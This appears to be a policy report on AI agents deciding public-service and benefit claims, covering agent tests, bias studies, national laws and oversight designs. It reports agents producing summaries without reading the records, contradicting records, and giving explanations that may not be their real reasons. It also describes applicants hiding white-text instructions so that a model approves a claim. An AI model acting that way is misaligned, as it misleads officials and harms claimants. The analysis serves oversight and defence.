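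Kozachek and Srivastava tested what agents do when their instructions leave the task open. They built four sets of files, each modelled on routine public-service work: allocating a city budget among residents' proposals, planning hospital wards, assembling a college course catalogue and monitoring waterways. Each set contained matters that needed attention, such as a review awaiting a decision or a gap in the data. The researchers knew the correct outcome for each matter, so they could check what an agent wrote against the records.

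Ten models worked through each set 15 times under each of four instructions, for a total of 2,400 runs. Three of the instructions were open-ended, such as "Do what you want." The fourth was to write a short text file summarising the files in the folder.

| | Open instructions | Explicit task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs that read the main records | 96.9% | 50.0% |
| Runs that produced a document or set themselves a task | 18.7% | 86.0% |

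Agents given open instructions usually read the records and then did nothing with them. When explicitly asked for a summary, they usually wrote one, but half the time without opening the records it was meant to cover. An official who asked such an agent to summarise a claimant's records could get a tidy document based on the file names.

The low output under open instructions is partly a product of the test, since no manager tells an employee to do whatever they want. The agents also couldn't ask questions. In 32.4% of the open runs they said they needed an instruction, as a sensible new employee might.

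The researchers therefore ran a further 600 trials with a more natural request: "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." Nine of the ten models behaved almost as before. They mentioned at least one outstanding matter in 59% of runs but worked on one in only 3.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced an older Claude model in this test, worked on an outstanding matter in 87% of its 60 runs. In 35% of them it also wrote a file that contradicted the records, for example by giving a wrong budget figure. No other model did so in this test, but most wrote little that could be wrong.

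Several of these models are small and most date from 2025 or earlier, so they are weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. Stronger models probably leave less work undone, but the study gives no reason to assume that they make fewer errors per case. In a repeat of one of the open tests, 40% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs contradicted the records, compared with 13% for its predecessor, though each model had only 15 runs.

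Small changes in wording had large effects on some models. In 60% of runs on the college files under one of the open instructions, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, stated that it needed an instruction. When the researchers tried two rewordings with the same meaning, the figure was 0% for one and 100% for the other. The person writing an agent's instructions can therefore change what it does without intending to or knowing it.

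The test costs about US$3 per model for each set of files, so an agency could easily run it on its own work. The researchers' university used the results to choose Mistral Small for advising applicants. That model wrote few files, but none of them contradicted the records. It was a reasonable choice for an adviser, but a benefits agency that avoided errors this way could leave claims unprocessed and people waiting without money.

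### Tests on disability, housing and asylum cases

Models do best at finding facts in documents. *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (2026) used them to extract information from 600 Canadian court decisions and concluded that they can now do this reliably, provided that people check the results. Of the 555 decisions that concerned refugees, 172 were classed as "unclear" on whether the person had claimed asylum in time, presumably because the decisions often didn't give the dates. An agent that handles claims would also have to work from a claimant's payslips and letters, which are much harder to read than a judge's written decision, and it would have to notice what was missing and ask for it.

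Decisions about need are harder to test because there is no agreed list of right answers. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) instead compares seven recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 18 physicians and 17 psychologists. The test cases were fictional people with conditions such as autism. The question was whether each person needed constant or long-term help because they could not meet their "basic life needs" alone. Polish disability boards have to answer this question, and a yes can bring a family significant support.

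The physicians and psychologists gave people similar ratings for functioning, but the physicians answered yes in 3.7 of ten cases on average and the psychologists in 5.4. Most physicians took "basic life needs" to mean things like eating, washing and getting out of bed, while most psychologists included communication and relationships. The models mostly used the physicians' definition and awarded support about as often as the physicians did.

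A Polish board includes doctors, psychologists and social workers, so this disagreement can arise among its members. An agent that replaced these boards would probably apply the physicians' reading nationwide, even though no minister had chosen it. Wodziński and colleagues acknowledge that different instructions might change the models' reading, but whoever wrote those instructions would then be deciding policy.

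They also found no significant link between how someone rated people's functioning and how often they awarded support, among either the models or the experts. They treat this as inconsistency, but with only 35 experts and 21 sets of model answers, the study could easily have missed a moderate link. Putting the bad news first, or attaching a photograph of an unhappy face, made no significant difference to either group.

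Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, tested whether a model gives the same answer twice. They had two models compare pairs of homeless households in St. Louis from their real questionnaire answers, turned the results into a ranking by need, and then repeated the process. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, agreement between a model's two rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.48. A household's place in the queue would have depended heavily on which run the agency used. The rankings also had almost nothing in common with the official vulnerability scores. Missing answers influenced some of the rankings, much as failing to reply could lead to a debt under Robodebt.

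The researchers had to keep the data confidential, so they used models small enough to run on their own machines, and these were already dated by 2025. They also tested larger models on ten published pairs of households, and these usually made the same choice each time they were given the same pair. The official scores are also an unreliable standard, because for families and young people, neither the scores nor the models predicted whom caseworkers helped. So the study is good evidence that some models are inconsistent, but it doesn't show that current models are, or that the tested models ranked the wrong households highest.

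Bias can enter through the way an applicant writes. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) used 100 questions about government benefits to test whether a model was more likely to tell users they were eligible if their writing suggested a particular identity. A tick-box form at least doesn't record how a claimant writes. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) proposes that models pre-screen immigration applications, partly because judges are overworked and human decisions discriminate, but warns that the models' training data may contain those same biased decisions.

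In almost all of these tests, a model receives a complete file and has to produce an answer. An agent would also choose what information to look for and whom to ask. Rystrøm and colleagues concluded in June 2026 that no existing test accurately measures how well agents perform administrative tasks.

### The argument from past failures

People who want officials to keep these decisions can make an argument from the failures of earlier systems:

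1. Taking away officials' discretion caused the harm.
2. Human judgement would have prevented it.
3. AI agents have the same defect as the earlier systems.
4. So people must keep the decision.

Removing human discretion caused only part of the harm. The loss of human fact-finding explains most of Robodebt's false debts, and in Arkansas nurses could no longer correct hours of care that were plainly too low. But savings targets and harsh rules also did damage. Dutch officials demanded full repayment even though they handled files by hand, and an AI agent with excellent judgement would have made the same demands if its instructions required them.

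The claim that human judgement would have prevented the harm is weaker, because it assumes an attentive official with time to think. When Michigan reviewed fraud findings that investigators had handled, it reversed 44% of them. Pokharel and colleagues found that the St. Louis caseworkers who made more exceptions on Mondays also made more early in the financial year, so a family's chance of getting one may have depended on the calendar. But officials do not always judge alone, and removing them also removes the discussions they have about cases. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reports that child-welfare workers discuss difficult families with colleagues and supervisors, and finds that language models by themselves do not replicate this process.

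The comparison between agents and earlier software is the most doubtful part of the argument, because agents can use the kinds of facts that the earlier systems ignored. Robodebt's software could not use a letter in which a woman explained that she had stopped work in December. An agent could read the letter, compare it with her bank statements and ask her employer for the dates. It could also consider that a job seeker who slept through a morning appointment came in that afternoon, or that a man can dress himself but leaves the gas on.

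This helps only if the agent is allowed to use what it learns. Under Australia's care rules, an agent that understood the man's dementia perfectly would still have to accept the level the formula gave him. But that is a defect in the rules, which bind an assessor in the same way.

So agents do not share the central defect of the earlier systems. There are four other reasons to be wary of them: their errors repeat, their stated reasons may not be the real ones, applicants can manipulate them, and they have no legal duties.

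### One error in every case

Suppose 100 caseworkers each decide 100 claims under a new rule, and each independently has a 5% chance of misreading it. On average, five of them will misread it and 500 of the 10,000 claims will be wrong, and the number of wrong claims will almost never exceed 1,500. If one model with the same 5% chance of misreading the rule decides all the claims, the average is still 500, but either none of the claims will be wrong or all 10,000 will be.

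When caseworkers disagree, the agency also gets a warning that some decisions may be wrong. If two sisters with the same circumstances get different answers, one of them will probably complain. People can't discover a mistake by comparing answers when one model gives everybody the same wrong one.

The example exaggerates the difference, because caseworkers learn from the same manuals and managers and so can share errors too. Dutch officials made the same harsh choice in thousands of files for years. An error shared by AI agents is easier to fix once somebody finds it, since the agency can correct one set of instructions and rerun every case instead of retraining 100 caseworkers.

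Averaging several runs of the same case reduces random error but not bias. In the earlier model of home care, the fixed rule had a loss of 16, and a decision-maker's loss was b² + t², the squared bias plus the variance of the random error. Suppose an agent has a bias of two hours and a random error with a standard deviation of six hours. Its loss on a single run is 4 + 36 = 40, which is worse than the rule. If the agency averages nine runs whose random errors are independent, the random part falls to 36/9 = 4 and the loss to 8, half the rule's. But if the bias is five hours, the loss can't fall below 25, however many runs the agency averages.

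The inconsistency in St. Louis looks like random error, which averaging could reduce. The narrow reading of "basic life needs" in the Polish test is a bias, and asking a second company's model may not correct it, because models from different companies can share a bias. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) asked GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok to divide social budgets for Spain and Germany, and all four deviated from the real budgets in a similar way. The paper attributes this to training data in which housing and youth unemployment get far more attention than pensions and healthcare. Dividing a national budget is very different from deciding a claim, but the result is a reason not to treat agreement among models as independent confirmation.

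### Reasons, manipulation and duty

Unlike the earlier systems, an agent can write a fluent explanation for every decision. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that these explanations may not reflect the real basis for a decision, and may persuade people even when they don't. Suppose an agent refuses a debtor's request for a waiver and writes that she has not documented her illness. She spends a month getting a doctor's letter, but the agent refuses again because the real cause was something else, perhaps the way she worded her request.

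In the Polish study, for example, one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, included communication in its definition of basic needs, as the psychologists did, but did not award support more often as a result. The models also scored much higher than the experts on a questionnaire about willingness to admit mistakes, but their scores were unrelated to their decisions. An agency therefore shouldn't take cautious language as a sign of careful judgement.

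People's explanations are not always accurate either, and an agent's are easier to check in one respect. An agent can decide a case again without remembering its first decision, which an official cannot do. If an agent says it refused an application because a doctor's letter was missing, the agency can add the letter, change nothing else and run the case again. If the answer is still no, the missing letter was not the deciding reason.

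Applicants can also influence an agent in ways that would not work on a person. A document might contain white text on a white background telling the model to approve the claim. An official would not see it on a printed page, but the agent might follow it. People can mislead officials too, but an official will usually remember someone who comes back with a new story. If an agent has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a claim each time, and someone submits ten slightly different versions, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Limiting the number of attempts would help, as long as people could still make real corrections.

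Applicants already use AI to write to governments. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions where this may have caused a surge in submissions. Some German social courts attribute most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to claims written with AI. Many of these applicants may have good claims that they could not have put into words before. But the surge gives agencies another reason to automate. Schmitz and colleagues expect the greatest risk in services that are complex and worth a lot of money, where decisions also most need judgement.

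Finally, an agent has no legal duty to the claimant. A human delegate who knows that a debt is false may face dismissal, an anti-corruption investigation or questions under oath, but these threats did not stop Robodebt, so they deserve little weight. An agent may also leave a better record, since a log of the files it opened does not depend on anyone's memory, while PwC had to interview 38 people about a single Dutch memo. But if nobody at the agency has considered the case, nobody was responsible for getting it right, even though the agency can explain what happened.

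### What survives for each of the four powers

| Power | Did its loss cause harm? | Would officials have prevented the harm? | Do agents share the earlier software's defect? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judging facts | Yes | Often, if they looked for independent evidence | Mostly not, if they can ask for what is missing |
| Choosing the consequence | Yes | Often in Australia, rarely in the Netherlands | No, but one reading may apply to everyone |
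| Assessing need | Yes in Arkansas, not measured in Australia | Probably in unusual cases | Partly, if they see only a form |
| Noticing and objecting | It probably made harm last longer | Not reliably, because managers could ignore them | Largely |

Decisions that depend on ordinary facts do not necessarily have to stay with people. An agent could do the work that Robodebt abandoned, writing to employers and matching payslips to fortnights, for 20,000 files a week. The agency would have to check the agent's figures, because even Claude Sonnet 4.5 contradicted records it had read. The case for having a person decide is stronger when the facts depend on whether somebody is telling the truth. An agent might treat asylum seekers more consistently than the Miami judges did, but it could be consistently wrong, and the government would rarely find out.

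People have a better claim than agents to choose the consequence, even if agents can weigh circumstances. When the law provides that an official "may" cancel a payment, it leaves open how much a missed appointment should matter compared with a month without income. A model will have an implicit answer from its training, but Parliament never debated that answer. An agent could still help by setting out the circumstances the delegate ought to consider. The Australian delegates who could have spared job seekers often lacked this information.

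The Polish and St. Louis studies don't settle whether an agent assesses need better than a nurse. An agency could find out by repeating the comparison of two assessors suggested earlier, with an agent replacing one of them, and later visiting the people they assessed differently. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to let an assessor overrule the agent, especially if she has visited the person at home and the agent has only read a form.

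The argument is strongest for noticing and objecting, although here people need only stay in contact with the cases, which they can do without deciding all of them. In principle an agent could be very good at noticing. It could read every file in a programme and report that 3,000 debts were calculated as if the person earned the same amount every fortnight, a pattern that a single officer might take months to see. But when Kozachek and Srivastava asked nine models to see what needed doing, the models mentioned outstanding matters far more often than they dealt with them, and they had no colleague to tell. An agent's warning, like an officer's, is useful only if it reaches somebody who has to respond.

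An AI agent's objections are an even less reliable safeguard. In the St. Louis study, GPT-4 at first declined to choose between homeless households because it was not qualified. The researchers prompted it again until it chose. Managers have to deal with reluctant officers one at a time, but if an agent refused, they could reword the instruction or switch to another model, and every case would go ahead.

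## Which decisions the law lets a machine make

Even if an agent judged waiver requests better than any delegate, an agency could not let it decide them unless the law allowed this. Governments have dealt with automated decisions in at least five ways:

- forbidding software to exercise discretion, as in Germany and Finland;
- allowing automated decisions but giving people a way to involve a human, as in the EU and the UK;
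- imposing stricter duties where more is at stake, as in Canada and the US federal government;
- requiring public employees to decide, as in American food assistance;
- rewriting the law so that it leaves no discretion, as in Denmark.

Australia has no general rule, but in August 2026 it passed an Act that appears to let software exercise discretion in its disability scheme.

Many of these rules concern software that decides a case outright. But an agent can also do nearly all the work and leave only the final approval to an official. For example, an agent might read a debtor's file, recommend refusing her a waiver and draft the letter, which an official then approves in 30 seconds. If a law restricts automated refusals but doesn't cover refusals like this one, an agency can avoid the law by calling the agent's output a recommendation.

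### Bans on automating discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, added in 2017, allows a fully automated decision only if another law permits it and the agency has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. That margin is the leeway courts leave an agency in applying certain vague terms, for example when examiners grade a candidate. An agency could therefore automate charging a fixed fee, but not withdrawing a licence under a law providing that it "may" do so.

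German benefit offices mostly work under a different code, the Social Code, which allows full automation unless something about the case calls for an official to handle it. The office must also consider relevant facts the claimant reports that the automated process would have missed.

Under Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, as amended in 2023, an authority can automate a decision if it has concluded in advance that such cases need no individual consideration, or if an official has already considered the matters that do. The result must follow from rules that people wrote beforehand, which excludes a language model that interprets the law afresh each time. Those affected must normally also be able to ask a human to reconsider the decision, free of charge.

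Robodebt automated fact-finding, so a ban on automating discretion would probably not have stopped it. The German duty to consider facts that claimants report might have helped people who replied to the letters they received, but it would have done little for those who did not.

Both countries' rules apply only to decisions that software makes by itself, so they don't cover the refusal the debtor received once an official approves it. The official must still exercise the discretion herself, and a German court can set aside the refusal if the official did not. But the debtor would first have to discover that the official spent only 30 seconds on the case.

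### A right to involve a human

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Governments can pass laws that permit such decisions if those laws include suitable safeguards.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organizations to avoid Article 22 by adding a human to the process. The credit agency SCHUFA had calculated how likely a loan applicant was to repay, and a lender had refused the loan. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, an AI agent's recommendation could count as an automated decision if officials nearly always follow it. But the case involved two separate companies, and courts may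 rule differently when one public agency both runs the agent and employs the official.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with rules that give agencies more freedom to automate significant decisions. Agencies must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data, which most disability claims contain. The safeguards apply where a decision has no "meaningful human involvement". A 30-second approval probably isn't meaningful, but the Act lets a minister define the term in regulations, so a future government could decide that it is.

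Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. The high-risk category includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, so it includes an agent that recommends refusals. An agent that only summarises files may be exempt, because the Act exempts some preparatory tasks, unless it profiles people. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

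The AI Act would not have covered Robodebt even if it had applied in Australia, because it excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and Robodebt's income averaging was such a rule.

### Duties that depend on the stakes

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers any system that assists or replaces an official's judgement in an administrative decision, so it applies even if the agent's output is called a recommendation. A federal department must first complete a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. The system may decide alone at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two, where the effects are hard or impossible to reverse.

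The debtor would therefore benefit from the directive's requirements on testing, notice and explanation. But at the upper levels the directive permits an agent to make recommendations, and an agency could claim that an official who approves 225 cases a day is making 225 final decisions.

In the United States, the White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before use, monitor it, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. An agent that makes recommendations is covered if its output is the "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects. Agencies decide for themselves whether their systems meet this test, a weakness shared with the 2025 inventories.

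Both documents are instructions from the executive to its own agencies. A government can change them more easily than a statute, and a claimant may not be able to enforce them in court.

### Requiring staff, or removing the choice

American food assistance has a simpler rule, which requires states to use public employees, hired on merit, to certify who is eligible. An AI agent therefore can't make the decision, but it can prepare everything the employee sees. In Indiana, state employees still made the final decisions under the state's contract with IBM, and many people lost their food assistance anyway.

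Denmark adapts its laws to suit software. Since July 2018, ministries drafting a bill have had to consider whether agencies could administer it digitally. The policy's seven principles favour simple rules, objective criteria and shared data, though they accept that some decisions need professional judgement. Under this approach, a law that lets officials waive a debt in "special circumstances" might be rewritten to cancel any debt below 10,000 kroner owed by someone who has been on benefits for a year. Ordinary code could apply that rule, so an AI agent would have nothing to recommend.

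This is more democratic because legislators debate the criterion in public instead of leaving a programmer to choose it. It can also help people who would not think to ask for a waiver. But a woman who owes 10,500 kroner and has just left a violent partner gets nothing, and neither an official nor an agent can help her. The parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal were in a similar position.

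### Whether a computer's letter is a decision

Australian courts have considered whether something a computer produces is a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax officer entered details into a template, and the computer generated a letter to a man who owed tax and interest. The letter offered to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which it described as including interest. He paid, but the tax office later told him the letter was a mistake and he still owed interest.

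Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The officer had never considered whether to forgive the interest, so there was no decision for the taxpayer to rely on. Justice Kerr dissented because he thought the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to automated systems, and that an agency should not be able to disown what looks like a decision because of what did or did not happen in an officer's mind.

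If courts applied the majority's reasoning to AI agents, an agency could disown a letter in which an agent had waived someone's debt. If an agent refused a claim, the claimant might have to show that a decision had been made before they could have it reviewed. The case concerned one officer and a badly worded template, so it is unclear how far the reasoning extends.

Parliament can avoid the problem by passing a law that treats the computer's action as an official's. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), written for agencies that want new legislation, advises that a system needs express legal authority to make a decision. It also advises that the law should name someone, usually a minister or senior official, as ultimately responsible. The note counts recommending a decision as automated decision-making too, but it requires express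 authority only where the system makes the decision.

### The framework Australia has not built

Parliament has authorised automated decisions one law at a time. The Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) counts 46 such authorisations in primary legislation. Only some include safeguards.

The Robodebt Royal Commission had criticised this patchwork. In recommendation 17.1, it said the government "should consider" legislation to create a consistent framework. The same recommendation set the firmer requirements on review, explanation and publication that the Ombudsman later found the health department had not met in aged care. Recommendation 17.2 was to consider giving a new or existing body the power to audit automated decisions for technical faults, fairness, bias and ease of use. The government committed to considering both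 ideas, which did not require it to change any law.

The consultation began in November 2024. By late May 2026 the government had published no report or recommendations from it, according to *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026), a submission from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government has since made the framework one of five priorities for AI safety and put the Attorney-General in charge of it. The Attorney-General's Department says work on the framework will also inform the government's decision on whether to have an audit body.

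Agencies have done little to explain their systems in the meantime. The federal information commissioner's office examined the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. iTnews reports that only four disclosed their use of automation, and none published a policy on how they used it.

### Discretion by computer in the disability scheme

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities, and had 774,456 participants at the end of March 2026. Parliament passed the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* on 19 August to cut the scheme's growth and reduce fraud, and the Governor-General signed it the next day (NDIS, 2026). The Federal Register of Legislation (2026) lists it as in force.

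The bill allowed a computer program to make "evaluative determinations", which it defined as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. The Senate amended the bill the day before it passed, but the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists no change to these powers.

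Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the government's explanation of the bill, describes a narrower power than the definition suggests. Before a program can make an evaluative determination, the agency's CEO must issue a "standard operating procedure" that lists particular circumstances and the result that must always follow from each. The circumstances have to be objective enough for a program to detect, and any case that doesn't fit them goes to a person. For example, the program might approve a shower chair if it costs less than a set limit, is on an approved list and fits the participant's plan.

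In practice the CEO exercises the discretion in advance for classes of cases, and the program sorts people into those classes. This is closer to the Finnish law than to letting an AI agent decide what is fair. An agency that fixed its answers in advance without an Act to authorise it would risk fettering its discretion, so the government had good reason to ask Parliament for the power.

The bill initially applied this power to four sections of the scheme's legislation, mostly about paying claims. The agency processes more than 660,000 claims a day, too many for staff to process by hand. The minister can add other sections through an instrument that Parliament may disallow. The Parliament of Australia's memorandum mentions age and residency requirements as possible additions.

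The bill also contained several safeguards:

- The law treats whatever the program does as the CEO's own action, which avoids the difficulty in *Pintarich* and keeps existing rights of review.
- The CEO can replace a result that is not "correct or preferable" and backdate the replacement.
- If the agency already has to send a notice of a decision, the notice must disclose that a computer made it.
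- The agency must publish each standard operating procedure seven days before the CEO makes it. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes an amendment in July that added this kind of advance notice.

A decision remains valid even if the notice is missing or the CEO failed to take reasonable steps to keep the program within the law. The government argues that doubts about the validity of thousands of daily decisions could disrupt people's support. This is a good reason to protect payments participants have already received, but a weaker reason to protect refusals. Participants can still go to court over other legal errors.

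### Where the limits may fail

A new deadline for claims shows how hard it can be to separate objective facts from judgement. The Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) explains that the bill cut the time for claiming payment from two years to 90 days, except in exceptional circumstances. The government's memorandum gives the time limit as an example of something a program can check objectively. A program can calculate that a claim was made after 95 days, but if the participant spent the previous month in intensive care, someone has to judge whether that is exceptional. The exception works as a safeguard only if the CEO's procedure refers late claims that include an explanation to a person.

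The limit could also loosen as software improves. A program that compares dates and prices can detect very few circumstances. A language model can read a hospital letter and produce an answer about whether the delay was reasonable, so a future CEO might argue that a program can detect reasonableness too. The requirement that circumstances be objective "in nature" should rule out that argument, but the CEO is the first to interpret those words.

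Brennan and colleagues, commenting on the bill as first introduced, knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly allowed automated systems to make discretionary decisions. They objected that Parliament cannot disallow the standard operating procedures, and that the minister could in theory use the power to add sections to automate the whole scheme. They wanted a ban on automating discretion except where the result clearly benefits the person. The shower chair would fit that exception. Such a ban would allow some wrongly approved payments in order to avoid wrongly refused support. That tradeoff is sensible for small purchases but expensive if fraudsters learn what the program approves.

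They also criticised the bill for letting only the CEO replace a computer's result. If the program got one claim in a thousand wrong, there would be 660 errors a day, and at one minute each the CEO would need 11 hours to correct them. The government gave this power to the CEO alone so that one senior official would be accountable for it. Participants have other remedies, such as complaints and ordinary reviews, so not every error would have to reach the CEO. But staff who notice a mistake can't use this power to correct it.

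Some of their objections have partial answers. They feared that participants might lose internal review because the CEO cannot normally review a decision the CEO has made, but the bill allowed the CEO to review decisions made by computer. They complained that every example in the original memorandum involved rejecting a claim, but the revised one includes automatic approval of cheap equipment. Their requests for independent testing with published error rates and for outside checks of the procedures are harder to dismiss. The bill required the CEO to report each year what kinds of results were wrong, but the CEO can report only the errors that someone has found.

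### The recommendation that needs no permission

These safeguards matter less if the agency can avoid them by having software recommend a result instead of deciding it. A note in the bill preserved other lawful uses of computers, and according to the government's memorandum, a program generally needs no statutory authority if it only helps a person decide, for example by recommending an outcome. An agent that advised refusing a participant's request would need no standard operating procedure, and the notice would not have to mention the agent.

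From April 2027 the agency is due to start moving participants to new plans, with budgets based on an assessment tool called I-CAN. Brennan and colleagues cite reports that staff will no longer be able to change the funding the tool generates and can only ask for another assessment with different inputs. An agency spokesperson said this was "not an automated system" because trained assessors would do the assessments. Australia's aged care assessors also interviewed people when Support at Home began, but they could not overrule the algorithm.

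Review may not make up for this. Under proposals from early 2026, the tribunal could order another assessment but could no longer change one of the new plans directly. In 2024–25, the agency's decision changed in 73% of cases taken to the tribunal. This suggests that many participants had good reason to want more than a second run of the same tool, although it is not the agency's overall error rate.

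The independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 to set one standard for automated decisions across all federal agencies. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) would require agencies to disclose where they automate decisions, provide human oversight and an override for high-risk ones, and offer a fast review. It is broader than the aged care override bill, which would fix only one programme, and the government's own aged care fix, which Chaney says applies only to "clearly incorrect" results. As a private member's bill, it is unlikely to pass the House of Representatives without the government's support, but it gives the Attorney-General a draft to work from.

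An official's power to override the agent would help the debtor only if the official had the time and information to use it. Whichever framework it adopts, Australia could at least use Canada's definition of an automated decision system, under which a system that assists an official's judgement must meet the same testing and explanation requirements as one that replaces it. An agency then couldn't avoid those requirements by calling the agent's refusal a recommendation.

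## Oversight designs for AI agents in government services

A law can require human oversight of an agent without specifying who checks what, or when. Agencies often oversee software by approving it at fixed points, which Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) argue suits agents badly in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*. They interviewed six officials from six German agencies (three federal, two state and one municipal) about how their organisations supervise digital projects. The officials described separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, which could have the power to veto a project. Project teams consulted these units when something changed, such as when they began using a new kind of data or added a feature. The units generally did not keep monitoring a project after approving it.

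This works tolerably for a conventional program, which follows the same rules until somebody edits it. An agent chooses its own steps, so it may combine two databases in a new way during routine work. If every such event needed approval, officials would have little time for anything else. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the departments using agents must do much of the daily oversight themselves, with some central supervision. But their interviewees said that staff in these departments often had heavy workloads and few digital skills.

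Six interviews are limited evidence, and Schmitz recruited the officials through a course that Schmitz coordinated. The interviews support the account of how some German agencies approve software. The conclusions about AI agents are plausible, but they are inferred from that account.

Official guidance has started to move beyond one-off approval. The *Agentic AI addendum*, which Australia's Digital Transformation Agency published in June 2026, requires a person to be accountable for what agents decide. A human must also be either "in the loop", approving steps, or "on the loop", watching an agent that runs by itself and intervening when necessary. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* is more cautious. It advises that public servants should make the final decisions in many settings, and it tells departments to plan for oversight staffing and reviewer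 fatigue. The UK Government's *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, covers agents built into everyday office software.

Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025) describes the human role as shifting from completing tasks to managing agents. A manager who no longer handles cases needs other ways to find problems and some power to act on them.

### Limiting what an agent can do

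The most reliable way to stop an agent from raising debts is to give it no software tool that can raise one. A written instruction is weaker, because the model may misread it or follow a contrary instruction hidden in a claimant's document. The Government of Canada recommends that agents start with permission only to read and draft, and get permission to send or change things only for the steps that need it. The Digital Transformation Agency requires each agent to have its own identity and access to only the information and tools it needs.

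An agency can use these permissions to divide the four powers. An agent might gather evidence, propose findings of fact and report problems, while people choose the consequence and decide what someone needs. Each handover takes staff time, and this arrangement can fail in two ways.

The first is a side effect in another system. The Canadian guide describes a hypothetical agent that drafts replies to the public and isn't supposed to close their cases. The case-tracking software closes some of them anyway, because it takes certain actions to mean the matter is finished. Australia's jobseeker penalties had a similar fault, since recording a failure also cancelled the payment. If cancelling the payment had needed a separate permission, a delegate would at least have had to cancel it deliberately.

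The other problem arises when the facts determine the result. Under the law that Robodebt was supposed to apply, a person's fortnightly earnings determined the debt. An agent that could make final findings about earnings would in effect decide the debt, even if a delegate's name was on the letter.

### Letting an agent say yes but not no

An agency can let an AI agent grant claims but not refuse claims or cut payments. The agent approves claims that clearly meet the rules and sends the rest to a human delegate. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) uses similar reasoning when it advises more scrutiny of decisions that could seriously harm someone than of those with brief, easily reversible effects. Under this limit, software alone could not have raised Robodebt's debts or cancelled job seekers' payments.

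An agency can decide whether staff should check an agent's approvals by comparing the cost of checking with the cost of the errors. Suppose an agent approves 8,500 of 10,000 claims, and 2% of its approvals are wrong by A$500 each. The errors cost A$85,000. Checking every approval for 20 minutes would take staff about 2,833 hours and cost A$170,000 at A$60 an hour, so the agency should accept the errors. If the average error were A$1,500, the errors would cost A$255,000, and checking would be worthwhile if it caught more than two-thirds of them.

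Approving a claim by mistake can hurt the recipient later. The Dutch benefits office paid parents first and checked afterwards, and some then had to repay several years of benefits. An agency that lets an AI agent approve claims should therefore not recover money from people who gave accurate information.

Delay can also have the same effect as a refusal. If an agent keeps asking for documents, the claimant gets nothing and has no decision to challenge. Each case needs a deadline after which a person takes it over. In aged care, the agency would have to define what counts as a refusal, because approving level 3 for someone who needs level 4 denies part of the help. The agency could send a case to a delegate whenever the agent chose a lower level than the assessor did.

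### An agent that investigates overpayments

Suppose tax records show that a cleaner earned A$14,000 last year, but she declared only A$11,000 while on benefit. The agent asks her for payslips and her employer for payroll records. It matches the wages to the fortnights in which she earned them, and ordinary code then calculates how much benefit she should have received. If she earned the other A$3,000 before her claim began, the agent closes the case.

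Suppose instead that she declared A$300 too little in each of four fortnights when she was already above the earnings allowance. At 50 cents in the dollar, the agency overpaid her A$600. The agent drafts a finding that shows the payslip for each fortnight, and a delegate takes over. The work might divide like this:

| Stage | The agent may act alone | The agent must escalate | Only a delegate may decide |
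| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering evidence | Read the file and ask for payslips and payroll records | Nobody replies, records conflict, or the person seems distressed | Whether to use legal powers to demand records |
| Working out the amount | Match wages to fortnights and run the calculation | A fortnight has no evidence, or the instructions don't cover the situation | Whether there was an overpayment |
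| Dealing with the result | Close a case where the evidence shows no debt | The person reports hardship or violence, or the agency may be at fault | Whether to raise, waive or recover a debt, or allege dishonesty |

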